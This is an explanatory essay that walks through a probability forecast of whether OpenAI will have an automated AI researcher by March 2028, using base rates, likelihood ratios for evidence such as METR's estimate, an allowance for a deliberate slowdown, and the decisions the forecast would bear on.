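### OpenAI's researcher by March 2028

A forecaster can apply this to a claim that is still open. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI reported "strong progress" on its next goal, an automated AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028, but it gave no probability.

A forecaster should first write down a test, before anyone has a reason to argue about it. Fortune (2026) describes the planned system as able to set its own research questions, whereas OpenAI's current intern works on tasks that people have already defined. eWeek compares the intern to "a parallel execution layer around human researchers". A reasonable test would be whether, by the end of March 2028, an outside evaluator finds that OpenAI's system can choose a worthwhile question in AI, investigate it and produce a result that specialists consider publishable, while people only supervise.

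The forecaster can start with the five capability claims by developers that have come due, three of which came fully true. With so few cases, it is common to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives four out of seven, or 57 percent. This claim had a longer horizon than those did when Altman first made it, and its wording is looser, so she might start at 50 percent. That figure already accounts for the claim coming from a developer and for any help that announcing a goal gives, because both applied to the earlier claims too. The intern is already one of the three successes, so she shouldn't count it again.

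Next she should ask how much more likely each new piece of evidence would be if OpenAI were on track than if it were not. OpenAI would probably report "strong progress" in either case, so she should give that phrase a ratio of perhaps 1.1, which raises her probability to about 52 percent. METR's estimate concerns a different company and only well-specified tasks, but outsiders made it and the two companies use similar methods. A ratio of 2 raises her probability to 69 percent. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of 2027 adds little, because it rests mainly on the same report. Google DeepMind found in October that AI had not significantly sped up its research as a whole, and a ratio of 0.7 for that finding lowers her probability to 61 percent.

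Finally, she should allow for people's reactions. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, but OpenAI has already paused training once and its leaders are calling for limits. If she assigns a one-in-eight chance to a slowdown long enough to miss the date, her final forecast is about 53 percent. If the warnings provoke a slowdown that causes the miss, she should record that separately, not as evidence that OpenAI had exaggerated what it could build.

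These ratios are all judgments, so it helps to try others. A sceptic who gives METR's estimate no weight because the data came from Anthropic ends at about 38 percent. Someone who thinks METR saw stronger evidence than it could publish, and so doubles the ratio to 4, ends at about 66 percent.

Whether this disagreement matters depends on the decision. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on independent evaluators to avoid $10 billion of damage if the automated researcher arrives on time. It should spend the money if the chance is above 10 percent. The sceptic and the believer both put it higher than that, so they agree, and the serious mistake would be to dismiss OpenAI's private knowledge altogether. A university considering closing its computer science doctoral programme because machines will soon do the research would want to be much surer than 66 percent, and its greater danger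 is trusting OpenAI too much. The two forecasters would give different advice only on a decision in between, such as an investment that pays off at even odds. An outside test of the system would do more to settle their disagreement than another announcement from OpenAI. If the company quietly stops mentioning March 2028, a forecaster should lower her forecast by more than she raised it for "strong progress".
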